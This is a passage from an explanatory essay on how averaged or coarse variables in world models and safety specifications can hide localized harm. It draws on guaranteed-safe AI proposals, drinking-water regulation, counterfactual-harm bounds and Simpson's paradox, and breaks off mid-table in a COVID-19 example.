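# Harms hidden below the resolution of a world model's state variables

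## What can a proof about a world model fail to see?

A safety proof for an automated system is a proof about a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts. To show that a controller will never poison a town's water, an engineer writes equations for how the controller's actions change the water, defines the acceptable outcomes in the same variables, and proves that the equations lead only to those outcomes. But the model is simplified, so one number may represent the water in a hundred neighborhoods, or over an hour in which it changed every minute. If the harm is confined to one neighborhood or one minute, that number may stay within its limit, and the proof will be correct even though people drink bad water.

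A model's resolution is how finely its variables distinguish real situations. Control theorists, reactor designers, climate modelers and regulators of dangerous industries have all had to deal with differences too fine for a model's variables to capture. The problem now matters for AI safety too, because some researchers propose to base the safety of powerful AI systems on proofs about world models.

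### The three components of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave these proposals a common name and form. A guaranteed-safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee, which three components produce together. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. The *safety specification* states mathematically, in the world model's variables, which outcomes or risks are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give such a guarantee, because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

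In the formal version, the world model is a function $m: S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$. It takes a state of the world in $S$ and an action in $A$, and returns a set of probability distributions over the system's next observation in $O$ and the next state of the world. It returns a set rather than a single distribution so that it can also represent uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy, which is a rule the system uses to choose its actions. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. The actual world enters this construction only through $m$ and its set of states, so the guarantee doesn't cover anything that the elements of $S$ leave out.

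Somebody therefore has to choose $S$ well. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the world model need not be complete, but it must describe the world finely enough to express the specification of interest. They say the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will work. They add in a footnote that a more abstract set of states can make some specifications easier to express and proofs more tractable, but may make the model less accurate.

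All of that is sensible, but the demand runs in one direction only. Given a specification, it tells the modeler how fine the model has to be. It does not tell anyone how fine the specification has to be. A limit on an average needs a model of the average and nothing finer, and such a model then meets the demand in full. The same gap appears in their definition of a guaranteed-safe system, under which the world model should cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification. An effect on one neighborhood is relevant to a limit on the town's mean only by the little it adds to the mean. (The definition also has the specification encode societal risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation, so the people who deliberate could in principle ask for more.)

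Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a program toward such guarantees since mid-2024. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for changing course: AI has advanced faster than the agency expected, and timely international consensus on deploying powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The agency has moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to tools that AI agents can use to produce formal models and proofs in bulk. The program's first domain is cybersecurity, and a longer list of possible domains includes water and wastewater operations. The program ends in late 2027. Ammann also writes that as the search for proofs scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. The choice of variables is one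 such assumption, and making proofs easier to produce does not improve it.

### A water system with one bad district

Suppose a city has 100 water districts of equal size, and a contaminant in the water harms people who drink it at concentrations above 50 units. A controller doses and routes the water, and its specification requires the mean concentration across the districts to stay at or below 10 units. The world model tracks this mean.

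Now suppose the level is 5 units in 99 districts and 400 in one. The mean is $(99 \times 5 + 400)/100 = 8.95$, about a tenth below the limit, so the proof succeeds even though people in the last district drink water at eight times the harmful level.

American drinking-water rules had a version of this problem. Chlorine reacts with organic matter in water to form byproducts, and epidemiologists have found a potential association between chlorinated water and bladder cancer. Rules from 1998 limited total trihalomethanes, a group of four such byproducts, to a yearly average of 0.080 milligrams per liter across all samples from a water system. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2006) changed the calculation. The system-wide average had allowed some locations to run high as long as others ran low. Byproducts tend to build up where water spends longer in contact with the disinfectant,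 such as far from the treatment plant or in dead ends of the network, so some customers were consistently getting elevated levels.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept the limit at 0.080 but now applies it at a finer resolution, to the annual average at each sampling location. It also made water systems search for the sites with the highest levels. The old sampling sites may have missed them, and an average for each location does little to protect a district where nobody takes samples.

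### Cells and hidden harm

Some notation makes the failure exact. A *concrete state* $x$ is the full situation, here a list of 100 concentrations $(x_1, \dots, x_{100})$. Let $X$ be the set of all concrete states, and let $\Phi$ be the function that takes each concrete state to the values that the model keeps. A *coarse variable* is a quantity that, like the mean, gives many concrete states the same value. The *cell* of a coarse value $z$ is the set of all concrete states that the model treats as one:

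$$\Phi^{-1}(z) = \{x \in X : \Phi(x) = z\}.$$

Let $H \subseteq X$ be the set of harmful states, and let $K$ be the set of coarse values that the specification accepts. The harm in $x$ is *hidden harm* when

$$x \in H \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi(x) \in K.$$

In the city, $\Phi(x)$ is the mean, $K$ is the interval from 0 to 10, and $H$ contains every state in which at least one district exceeds 50. The cell of 8.95 contains the state with one district at 400, the state with every district at 8.95, and a state with one district at 895 and the others at 0. However good the verifier is, it cannot distinguish these states using only the value 8.95.

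A model can express the boundary between harmful and harmless states if and only if $H$ is a union of cells, meaning that no cell contains both kinds of state. If a cell does contain both, any specification gets some of its states wrong, because accepting the cell allows the harmful states and rejecting it forbids the harmless ones.

Deciding what belongs in $H$ is a separate and harder problem. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues say an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome whose utility is below some default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. They define utility over a single outcome variable and say this loses no generality, because several outcomes can always be combined into one. That is true if the combined variable preserves each outcome, as a list of all 100 concentrations does. Suppose instead that the outcome variable is the mean concentration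 and the default is a mean of 10. A controller that sends the bad water to one district produces a mean of 8.95, which is better than the default, so by this definition it has harmed nobody.

### Why a sound abstraction is not enough

Formal verification has a standard for when a simplified model deserves trust. The model must be a *sound abstraction*, which means that its predictions include everything the detailed system can do, as seen through the coarse variables. Write $F(x,u)$ for the set of concrete states that can follow $x$ under the action $u$ (a set, because disturbances may push the system various ways), and $\hat F(z,u)$ for the set of coarse values that the model predicts after $z$. The abstraction is sound if, for every $x$ and $u$,

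$$\Phi(F(x,u)) \subseteq \hat F(\Phi(x),u).$$

If the real city runs for an hour and we then compute its mean, the result must be one of the means the model predicted. Dalrymple and colleagues state the same condition for probability distributions as $f \circ a \preceq a \circ g$, where $f$ is the detailed dynamics, $a$ is the relation from detailed to abstract states, $g$ is the abstract dynamics, and compositions are read from left to right. They also rank world models by how much safety each would provide. Models verified as sound abstractions of physical law are at the highest level that still uses a world model.

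Soundness carries over from one step to the next. *On Abstraction-Based Controller Design With Output Feedback* (2020) shows in general that if a system and its abstraction start from matching states and receive the same inputs, they still match after any finite number of steps. So if the model's mean never leaves the range from 0 to 10, the city's true mean never leaves it either. But this guarantee covers only the mean, and a city with one district at 400 units satisfies it at every step.

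Discounting for errors in the model does not help either. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, so a property proved over $n$ steps should hold in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$, or about 0.90 for $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps. But the water model can predict the mean perfectly at every step, so that $\epsilon$ is zero and there is no discount to apply, while the last district still has 400 units.

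The proof lacks a premise, one that control theorists state openly. Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis*, divide a continuous state space into a grid of boxes and design a controller on the grid. Their model allows a move from one box to another if any state in the starting box could make that move within one time step. The theorem that lets them carry the controller back to the real system needs soundness (in a version which also requires that every action available in the model be available in the system). It also needs a link between the specifications: whenever a run of the model meets its specification, every matching run of the real system must meet the original one. For a safety limit it is enough that, for every concrete state,

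$$\Phi(x) \in K \implies x \notin H,$$

and this is just the absence of hidden harm. The water proof has soundness and lacks the link.

The link was lost because the city's engineers wrote their specification in the model's variables from the start, as the guaranteed-safe framework has them do. Hsu and colleagues begin with a safe set of concrete states and translate it to the grid, which requires them to ask what each box contains. The engineers had no concrete safe set to translate, so they never had to ask that question.

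### Accepting a cell only if every state in it is safe

A simple rule restores the link. Accept a coarse value only if every concrete state in its cell is safe:

$$K^* = \{z : \Phi^{-1}(z) \cap H = \varnothing\}.$$

Hsu and colleagues do this for their grid, where a box counts as safe only if it lies wholly inside the safe set. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) applies the same rule to the forbidden region, requiring the controller to avoid every cell that contains any part of it. Accepting only the values in $K^*$ rules out hidden harm. $K^*$ is also the largest set that can be accepted safely, as long as every state in $X$ can really occur, because any further value would add a cell that contains a harmful state.

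The rule rejects safe states along with harmful ones, and for an average it is almost too strict to use. If the mean is $m$, all of the contaminant could be in one district, at a concentration of $100m$. The cell is safe throughout only if $100m \le 50$, so the rule lowers the highest permitted mean from 10 units to 0.5. It therefore rejects a city with 5 units in every district, even though that is a tenth of the harmful level.

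A grid usually rules out fewer safe states. Boxes that straddle the edge of the safe set are excluded, but those well inside it remain, and smaller boxes waste less at the edge. Smaller boxes also make predictions tighter. The construction in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) over-approximates the states that the system can reach, and the error shrinks with the box. With large boxes, the model has to allow for so many possible next states that the search may find no controller. That failure is inconvenient but visible, whereas a limit on a mean can fail to protect one district without any sign of it in the proof.

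Finer boxes take more computation. Hsu and colleagues estimate that building the abstraction takes on the order of $(1/\eta)^n$ computation, where $\eta$ is the width of a box and $n$ is the number of dimensions. With ten intervals for each district, the city's state space has $10^{100}$ boxes, while the mean, divided into ten intervals, has ten. The full grid is too large to build, which is why people use the mean. Hsu and colleagues reduce the computation by starting with large boxes and computing small ones only where the large ones leave safety undecided.

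Choosing a better coarse variable can also reduce the number of safe states the rule refuses. The highest concentration in any district is a single number too, and a rule based on it refuses no safe states, because a state is safe exactly when its maximum is 50 or less. But to predict the next maximum, a modeler has to know how the contaminant moves between districts, which can often be ignored when predicting the mean. Engineers may also be able to prove that some states in a cell cannot occur. For example, if mixing in the pipes keeps every district within 30 units of the mean, then no district can exceed 40 when the mean is 10, and the original limit is safe after all. But that proof is about individual districts, so it has to come from outside the coarse model.

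### What models merge

An average over districts merges places. Models lose the same kind of information in other ways, and often in several at once.

A district's figure of 5 units covers everybody who drinks the water there, but a dose that most adults tolerate may harm someone more vulnerable. Jiang (2024), in *Introduction to the Stage 1 and Stage 2 Disinfectants and Disinfection Byproducts*, an EPA presentation, notes that microbes in drinking water are a greater risk to people with weakened immune systems. A limit on the microbe count doesn't account for this difference in risk.

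Jiang also gives an example of merging over time. At a sampling point in a town hall, four consecutive quarterly readings of trihalomethanes are 0.086, 0.033, 0.088 and 0.103 milligrams per liter. Three exceed the limit of 0.080, but the average of all four is 0.078, so the location complies. EPA acknowledged in 2006 that the new rule would still permit single samples above the limit. Whether this hides any harm depends on $H$. These byproducts are suspected of causing harm through prolonged exposure, so a yearly average may be roughly the right variable. For chlorine dioxide, a disinfectant, the same rules require daily samples, and two days of high readings can count as an acute violation.

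The rules add an early warning for trihalomethanes, calculated by giving the latest quarter double weight. In Jiang's example, the warning value is $(0.033 + 0.088 + 2 \times 0.103)/4 = 0.082$, which is over the limit and requires the operator to review how the system runs. The next quarterly reading is 0.120, which brings the yearly average to 0.086, also over the limit. Models that check the state only at intervals also group different moments together, and the guarantee Hsu and colleagues prove holds at the sampling instants.

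Numerical bins can merge safe and harmful values. Suppose a sensor reports only whether a concentration is below 20 units, between 20 and 100, or above 100, and the harmful level is 50. Concentrations of 30 and 90 give the same report, so the all-states-safe rule has to refuse both. Totals can also hide differences that matter. In Jiang's table, the health goal is zero for two of the four trihalomethanes and 0.06 milligrams per liter for a third, but the enforceable limit applies to the sum of all four, and a sum of 0.07 does not show how much of each is present.

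The merging is hardest to inspect when the features are learned. A neural network trained as a world model compresses its observations into internal numbers. Because nobody writes down $\Phi$, nobody can list the states in a cell and check them against $H$. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns against inferring the safety of world models from their predictive accuracy alone.

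## How many people can be harmed while the average stays within its limit?

A limit on an average does restrict how many people can come to harm, provided that the quantity cannot be negative. Pick a threshold $t$. Everyone at or above it adds at least $t$ to the total, so too many such people would push the mean over its limit. Markov's inequality puts this exactly, for any nonnegative quantity $X$:

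$$P(X \ge t) \le \frac{E[X]}{t}.$$

In the city with 100 water districts, the mean had to stay at or below 10 units, and harm began above 50. At most $10/50$, or a fifth, of the districts can therefore reach 50. Twenty districts at exactly 50 would bring the mean to its limit, so at most 19 can exceed 50. A city with 52 units in 19 districts and none in the rest complies, with a mean of 9.88.

The contaminant can also collect in one place. One person among $N$ can bear $N$ times the mean if everybody else bears nothing, so a single district could have 1,000 units, twenty times the harmful level. The worst case grows with the number of districts, so in a city with 1,000 districts and the same limit on the mean, one district could have 10,000 units.

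An engineer can also use the inequality to choose the limit. If no more than one of the 100 districts may exceed 50 units, the mean must stay at or below 1, because two districts above 50 would bring the total over 100. If no district may exceed 50, the limit is 0.5, the same as under the all-states-safe rule. An engineer who picks a limit between 0.5 and 10 is also deciding, perhaps without knowing it, how many districts may have harmful water.

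### When gains cancel losses

Markov's inequality doesn't hold for quantities that can be negative, such as a change in someone's health. If one person in a population of $N$ gains $N-1$ units and each of the others loses one, the average change is zero and $N-1$ people are worse off. New drugs, policies and software features are commonly tested by whether the average falls, but when individual gains can be large, this test puts almost no limit on the number of people who lose.

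If the only outcomes are good and bad, one person's gain is no bigger than another's loss, so at most half of the people can be worse off while the average holds steady. These losses are harder to find than contaminated water, which an inspector can detect by measuring the contaminant's concentration in every district. Nobody can measure what a drug did to a particular patient, because that effect is the difference between what happens with the drug and what happens without it, and each patient experiences only one of the two.

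Statisticians call the two results the patient's *potential outcomes*: $Y(0)$ under the existing option and $Y(1)$ under the new one. Let 1 stand for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. The *average treatment effect* (ATE) is $E[Y(1)-Y(0)]$, which equals the share of people who gain minus the share who lose. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studies the losers separately. The *fraction negatively affected* (FNA) is the share of people who would do well under the existing option and badly under the new one:

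$$\text{FNA} = P(Y(0)=1,\ Y(1)=0).$$

Kallus gives the example of a website where half of users click when shown version A and half click when shown version B. Switching from A to B may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and vice versa. The average treatment effect is zero in both cases, but the fraction negatively affected is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

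### What a trial can establish

In general, a trial can bound the FNA but can't determine it exactly. Let $X$ be what the researchers know about each person before treatment, such as age or medical history. Among people with the same $X$, let $\mu_0$ be the success rate under the existing option and $\mu_1$ the rate under the new one. Researchers can learn both rates from a large randomized trial.

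Now consider the people in this group whom the change harms. All of them would succeed under the existing option, so their share is at most $\mu_0$. All of them fail under the new one, so it is also at most $1-\mu_1$. For the lower bound, note that the people who would succeed under the existing option either succeed under both or lose from the change. Those who succeed under both make up at most $\mu_1$ of the group, so the losers make up at least $\mu_0-\mu_1$ (or at least zero, if that is negative). Averaging over all groups gives

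$$E[\max(\mu_0-\mu_1,\,0)] \;\le\; \text{FNA} \;\le\; E[\min(\mu_0,\,1-\mu_1)].$$

Kallus proves that these bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is consistent with the data. A bigger trial of the same kind therefore could not narrow them.

Suppose a clinic is about to replace an old drug with a new one, and 50% of patients do well on either. With no other information, $\mu_0=\mu_1=0.5$ and the FNA lies in $[0, 0.5]$. Next, suppose that half of the patients are under 60 and the researchers look at the age groups separately. Among younger patients the success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and among older patients it rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The FNA among the younger patients is then between 0.8 and 0.9, and among the older ones it is between 0 and 0.1. Over the whole clinic it lies in $[0.4, 0.5]$. The average effect is still zero, but now the clinic knows that the switch would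 harm at least 40% of its patients. (Averages can also point the opposite way from all of their subgroups, which is a separate problem.)

Randomization doesn't remove the remaining uncertainty. It makes the patients on each drug comparable, so the trial gives the right success rate for each drug. But the FNA depends on how the two outcomes pair up within the same person, and the trial observes only one outcome per patient. Each group contains four kinds of people, who would succeed on both drugs, on neither, on only the old one or on only the new one. The two success rates and the requirement that the four shares add up to 1 give only three equations for the four unknown shares.

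Kallus calls the function that turns the full set of potential outcomes into the observed data a coarsening function, and it works just like the map $\Phi$ in the water example. All the ways of pairing outcomes that produce the same trial data form one cell. The width of the bounds shows how much the FNA varies within that cell, and from Kallus's proof it is

$$E[\min(\mu_0,\ 1-\mu_0,\ \mu_1,\ 1-\mu_1)].$$

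The width is zero only if, in practically every group, at least one option has a certain outcome. For example, if a disease always kills untreated patients, a treatment cannot kill anyone who would have lived without it. In most trials, though, people with the same recorded characteristics have different outcomes under each option.

The kind of world model that Dalrymple and colleagues propose has the same gap, because it does not specify which outcomes under one action correspond to which outcomes under another. They define harm by comparing what happened with an alternative, so a proof about harm in that sense needs more than the model's predictions for each action, unless the state is detailed enough to leave little to chance.

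### Job counseling in France

Kallus applied the bounds to a large randomized experiment in which unemployed people in France received standard services, intensive counseling from private agencies, or a similar program from a public agency. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Kallus considered a hypothetical switch from the private program to the public one.

On average, the switch looks harmless or slightly good, raising the reemployment rate by 1.22 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8). The relative increase is 4.9%, which implies that about a quarter of the participants found work under each program. Without further information, the FNA could be anything from zero to about 25%.

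Kallus then added what the researchers knew about each participant beforehand, including age, education, work experience, salary target and region. These facts did not predict outcomes very well, but the lower bound on the FNA and the lower end of its confidence interval both rose above zero. So some people who would have found work with private counseling would not have found it with public counseling. The same held for a switch from standard services to either intensive program.

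The lower bound is fairly trustworthy even though Kallus estimated it with simple linear models. It equals the total loss across all groups whose success rate falls. With enough data, an analyst who misjudges which groups those are will get a smaller total and so understate the harm.

In *Treatment Effect Risk*, Kallus (2022) measured the same switch's average effect on the worst-affected share of people. At 90% confidence, a group containing 56% of the participants had a negative average effect. This doesn't mean that the switch harmed 56% of them, because with a yes-or-no outcome and an average effect of 1.22 points, at most 49.4% can lose. A group with a negative average can include many people whom the switch doesn't affect or even helps. Kallus found no significant risk from the same switch when describing participants by only four characteristics (age, dropping out of high school, African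 origin and living in the Paris region).

### Narrowing the bounds

The extreme values of the FNA require rather strange populations. To reach the upper bound in the clinic before the split by age, every patient who does well on the old drug must do badly on the new one, and vice versa. Patients in good general health will often do well on both. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, turn this intuition into an assumption about the correlation $\rho$ between the two potential outcomes among people with the same $X$. For such a group,

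$$\text{FNA} = \mu_0(1-\mu_1) - \rho\sqrt{\mu_0(1-\mu_0)\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)}.$$

If the outcomes are independent, $\rho$ is zero and the FNA is $\mu_0(1-\mu_1)$. A positive correlation makes the FNA smaller. If an expert can give a plausible range for $\rho$, we can calculate a range for the FNA, although no experiment on these outcomes alone can confirm that range.

Wu and colleagues used records of 5,735 critically ill patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter placed in the pulmonary artery during their first day in intensive care. They estimate that the procedure raised the 30-day death rate by 5.5 percentage points. Under the original bounds, it harmed between 7.4% and 29.0% of patients. If the correlation is not negative, the upper bound falls to 20.7%. Doctors chose who got the catheter, so all these figures also assume that the 72 recorded characteristics account for the differences between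 patients who got it and those who did not.

The correlation assumption can be reasonable for similar people but false for a mixture of them, as the clinic example shows. Within each age group it is quite plausible, and it narrows the bounds on the FNA from $[0.4, 0.5]$ to $[0.4, 0.41]$. But if an analyst has no data on age and applies the assumption to all patients at once, the formula gives an upper bound of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, although the switch harms at least 40% of them. The bound is wrong because the old drug works mainly for the young and the new one mainly for the old, so the two outcomes have a strong negative correlation across the whole clinic.

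An assumption about $\rho$ can also reveal harm behind a good average. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a treatment raises the success rate from 25% to 50%. Without an assumption about $\rho$, the lower bound on the FNA is zero, as it always is for a group that gains on average. But if the correlation is at most 0.3, the formula gives an FNA of at least 6%. Wu and colleagues suggest using these bounds in the decision rule. A cautious planner would maximize the average benefit while keeping the *upper* bound on the FNA below a set level, and an optimistic one would constrain only the lower bound. The cautious rule is the natural choice for a safety specification, because it accepts a policy only if every population consistent with the data meets the limit. With a 10% limit, it would reject the clinic's switch even before anyone looked at age, while the optimistic rule would accept it.

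More experiments may help too. Wu and Mao (2025), in *The Promises of Multiple Experiments*, combine several of them to identify the joint distribution of potential outcomes. A simple case shows how this could work. Suppose that in two hospitals the same fraction $a$ of those who would do well on the old drug also do well on the new one, and the same fraction $b$ of the others do. If the success rates are 0.5 on both drugs in one hospital, and 0.8 on the old drug and 0.62 on the new in the other, then

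$$0.5a+0.5b=0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8a+0.2b=0.62,$$

so $a=0.7$ and $b=0.3$. In the hospital with equal success rates, the switch harms $0.5\times(1-0.7)$, or 15%, of the patients. All of this depends on the two hospitals sharing $a$ and $b$, which they may not.

Similar bounds exist when outcomes are amounts rather than successes and failures, but they can be very wide. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) estimates what share of borrowers would pay more if lenders had to use a structured repayment plan. Without assumptions about how each borrower's cost under one plan relates to their cost under the other, the share could be anywhere from a few percent to 72%. It can be narrowed to a single number only if every borrower would keep the same rank in the distribution of costs under both plans.

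Developers can sometimes tell from a system's design where its harm must arise. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies AI systems that give a human expert a short list of possible answers and require the expert to choose from it. Such a list can raise average accuracy, but if it omits the right answer, an expert who would have been right alone will be wrong. Straitouri and colleagues assume that removing wrong answers from a list never causes an expert to miss the right one, so these are the only cases of harm. Developers can count them before deploying the system, using only experts' unaided answers.

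They can't verify that assumption, since it compares two answers from the same expert on the same case. A weaker assumption, that shorter lists don't lower experts' *rate* of success when the right answer is on them, can be tested, but it gives only bounds on the frequency of harm. Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and harm in real human predictions. Their method lets a developer keep the expected frequency of harm below a chosen level. That frequency is also an average over cases, so the harm could still fall mostly on one kind of case.

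### Should the specification count these harms at all?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that it should. They describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients and two treatments for it. A gentle treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A drastic one cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so a comparison of average effects ranks them as equal. But the gentle treatment kills no one who would have lived without it, while half of the 20% who die from the drastic one would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10% of patients. A trial that records only survival can't distinguish the treatments, because it bounds the FNA between 0 and 0.2 for both, so doctors also need to know how the treatments work.

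Richens and colleagues define harm as the amount by which a person is worse off than under a fixed default action, and benefit as the amount by which they are better off. They prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. This difference is $0.3-0$ for the gentle treatment and $0.4-0.1$ for the drastic one, so someone who maximizes expected utility is indifferent between them. To break the tie, Richens and colleagues subtract $\lambda$ times the harm from the utility, where $\lambda$ sets how much the decision-maker cares about avoiding harm. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose somewhat below the most effective one cuts expected harm by 90% and loses only 2% of the benefit.

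They also prove that no objective based only on the context, the action and the outcome can reliably replace this penalty. Under mild conditions, any such objective will recommend needless harm after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the system retrains. This result matters for specifications of the same form, though it doesn't show that such a change is likely.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, object that minimizing this kind of harm can rank options in a circle. They imagine three options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease, and rank six outcomes from worst to best: death, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, latent tuberculosis, cure with side effects, and cure without side effects. With no treatment, one-sixth of patients die and the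 rest still have latent tuberculosis. With strong antibiotics, half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis and half are cured with side effects. With weak antibiotics, five-sixths develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis and one-sixth are cured without side effects.

| Change of treatment | Share of patients who do worse | Share who do better |
|---|---|---|
| None to strong | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 2/3 |
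| Strong to weak | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| None to weak | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

A clinic that switches treatments whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics leave most patients worse off than no treatment, so the same rule would send the clinic back to no treatment. The rule counts how many patients gain or lose but not how much, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea.

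Sawant and Stensrud prefer an *interventionist* definition, in which a treatment is harmful if it lowers expected utility. Each treatment then gets a single number, so the ranking can't be circular, and an ordinary trial can supply the outcome rates. But somebody has to choose the utilities, and the ranking depends on that choice. With utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 from worst outcome to best, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment comes last, but with 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 the order is reversed. The distinction that Richens and colleagues wanted is also lost, since the gentle and drastic treatments count as equally good under this definition.

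The objection is decisive against counting losers, but it does not apply to the harm penalty. Suppose the clinic switches only when the gain in expected utility exceeds $\lambda$ times the expected harm relative to its current treatment. Harm is never negative, so every switch raises expected utility, and the clinic can never return to a treatment it has switched away from. However, this rule favors whatever the clinic already does. If the utilities are 1 to 6, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5, and any positive $\lambda$ keeps the clinic on its current treatment.

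The penalty also depends on facts that trials cannot determine. With those utilities and no treatment as the default, the expected harm is between 2/3 and 1 for strong antibiotics and between 2/3 and 5/6 for weak ones. These ranges overlap, so even perfect trial data would not show which does less harm.

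## When does an average point the opposite way from its subgroups?

In the clinic that switched drugs, the average effect was zero because older patients gained as much as younger ones lost. An average can even improve while every subgroup gets worse. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) traces the observation to Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903.

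Suppose a company installs a new driving controller in its driverless cars, and the safety specification limits crashes per million miles across the whole fleet.

| | City | Highway | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 320 crashes in 80 million miles (4 per million) | 20 in 20 million (1 per million) | 340 in 100 million (3.4 per million) |
| New controller | 100 crashes in 20 million miles (5 per million) | 120 in 80 million (1.5 per million) | 220 in 100 million (2.2 per million) |

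The fleet's crash rate falls by more than a third, even though the rate rises by a quarter in the city and by half on highways. If the specification allows three crashes per million miles, the old controller fails and the new one passes.

### How the weights reverse the result

The fleet's rate $R$ is a weighted average of the rates on the two types of road. If $w$ is the share of miles in the city, and $r_c$ and $r_h$ are the city and highway rates, then

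$$R = w\,r_c + (1-w)\,r_h.$$

For the old controller this is $0.8\times4+0.2\times1=3.4$, and for the new one it is $0.2\times5+0.8\times1.5=2.2$. Both rates went up, but the weights moved toward highways, where crashes are rarer under either controller. The total change splits into a part that comes from the rates and a part that comes from the weights:

$$2.2-3.4=\underbrace{0.8(5-4)+0.2(1.5-1)}_{+0.9}+\underbrace{(0.2-0.8)\,5+(0.8-0.2)\,1.5}_{-2.1}.$$

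On the old mix of roads, the new controller would have had 4.3 crashes per million miles.

Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, derive two conditions that any such reversal needs. For the fleet, these mean that the two controllers must drive different mixes of roads and that some roads must be more dangerous than others. The rates must also overlap. If the new controller's rate on its safest road were above the old one's rate on its most dangerous road, no mix of roads could make the new controller look better. Here those rates are 1.5 and 4, so a reversal is possible, and it appears when the new cars drive less than about 54% of their miles in the city.

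The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables contained a reversal. But companies don't choose roads at random, and one that is nervous about a new controller will probably try it on easy roads first. That shift toward easy roads can produce a reversal.

### Which figure is right?

That depends on why the cars changed roads. If the company's managers sent the new cars to the highways, the lower total reflects that decision, and the new controller is more dangerous wherever it drives. If both controllers received the same kinds of trip requests and the new one picked highway routes more often, the change of roads is part of what the controller does, and the lower total correctly measures its effect on crashes per mile.

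Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, gives a general criterion for this choice. An analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Comparing the controllers road by road gives the right answer if the type of road meets two conditions:

1. It is not an effect of the controller.
2. It blocks every path between the controller and crashes that has an arrow pointing *into* the controller.

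Paths of that second kind create a misleading association. In the fleet whose managers chose the roads, for example, the type of road influenced both which controller was driving and how many crashes there were. Pearl calls this test the *back-door criterion*. When the road passes it, the effect of a controller is

$$P(\text{crash}\mid do(\text{controller}))=\sum_{\text{road}}P(\text{crash}\mid\text{controller},\text{road})\,P(\text{road}),$$

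where $do$ means that somebody sets the controller, rather than merely observing which one a car has. The important part is $P(\text{road})$, which is the same for both controllers. The two fleets together drove half their miles on each type of road, so the adjusted rates are 2.5 for the old controller and 3.25 for the new one. If the controller picks the route, the road fails the first condition and the analyst should use the totals.

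Pearl also proves that an action that makes an event more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely overall, as long as the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. So a controller that causes more harm on every road can lower total harm only by changing how much driving happens on each road.

Crash data alone cannot show which of these cases is real, because either process could have produced every number in the table. Both figures could be wrong if the managers also kept the new cars off the road in bad weather, because the analyst would then have to adjust for weather too. Pearl constructs a diagram in which adjusting for five variables, one after another, can reverse the result each time. Software can look for reversals, but the *De-paradox Tree* algorithm of Teng and Lin (2026), for example, still relies on its user to supply causally suitable variables.

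The company could avoid much of this guesswork by assigning each trip request to a controller at random. The two controllers would then get similar trips, and any systematic difference in the roads they used would come from their choice of routes.

Even if the total is the right measure of the controller's effect, it can hide harm. City crashes fall from 320 to 100, but highway crashes rise from 20 to 120, so people who mostly use highways are in more danger. The total also compares crashes per mile, not per trip. If the new routes are more than about 55% longer, crashes per trip go up.

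### A reversal in COVID-19 deaths

In early 2020, a larger share of confirmed Covid-19 patients had died in Italy than in China, even though Italy's death rate was no higher in any age group and was lower in every group over the age of 9. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compared Chinese figures from February 17 with Italian ones from March 9. Italy had 357 deaths among 8,026 confirmed cases (4.4%), and China had 1,023 among 44,672 (2.3%).

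| Age | Died, Italy | Died, China | Share of cases, Italy | Share of cases, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 17.4% | 22.4% |
| 60–69 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 17.7% | 19.2% |
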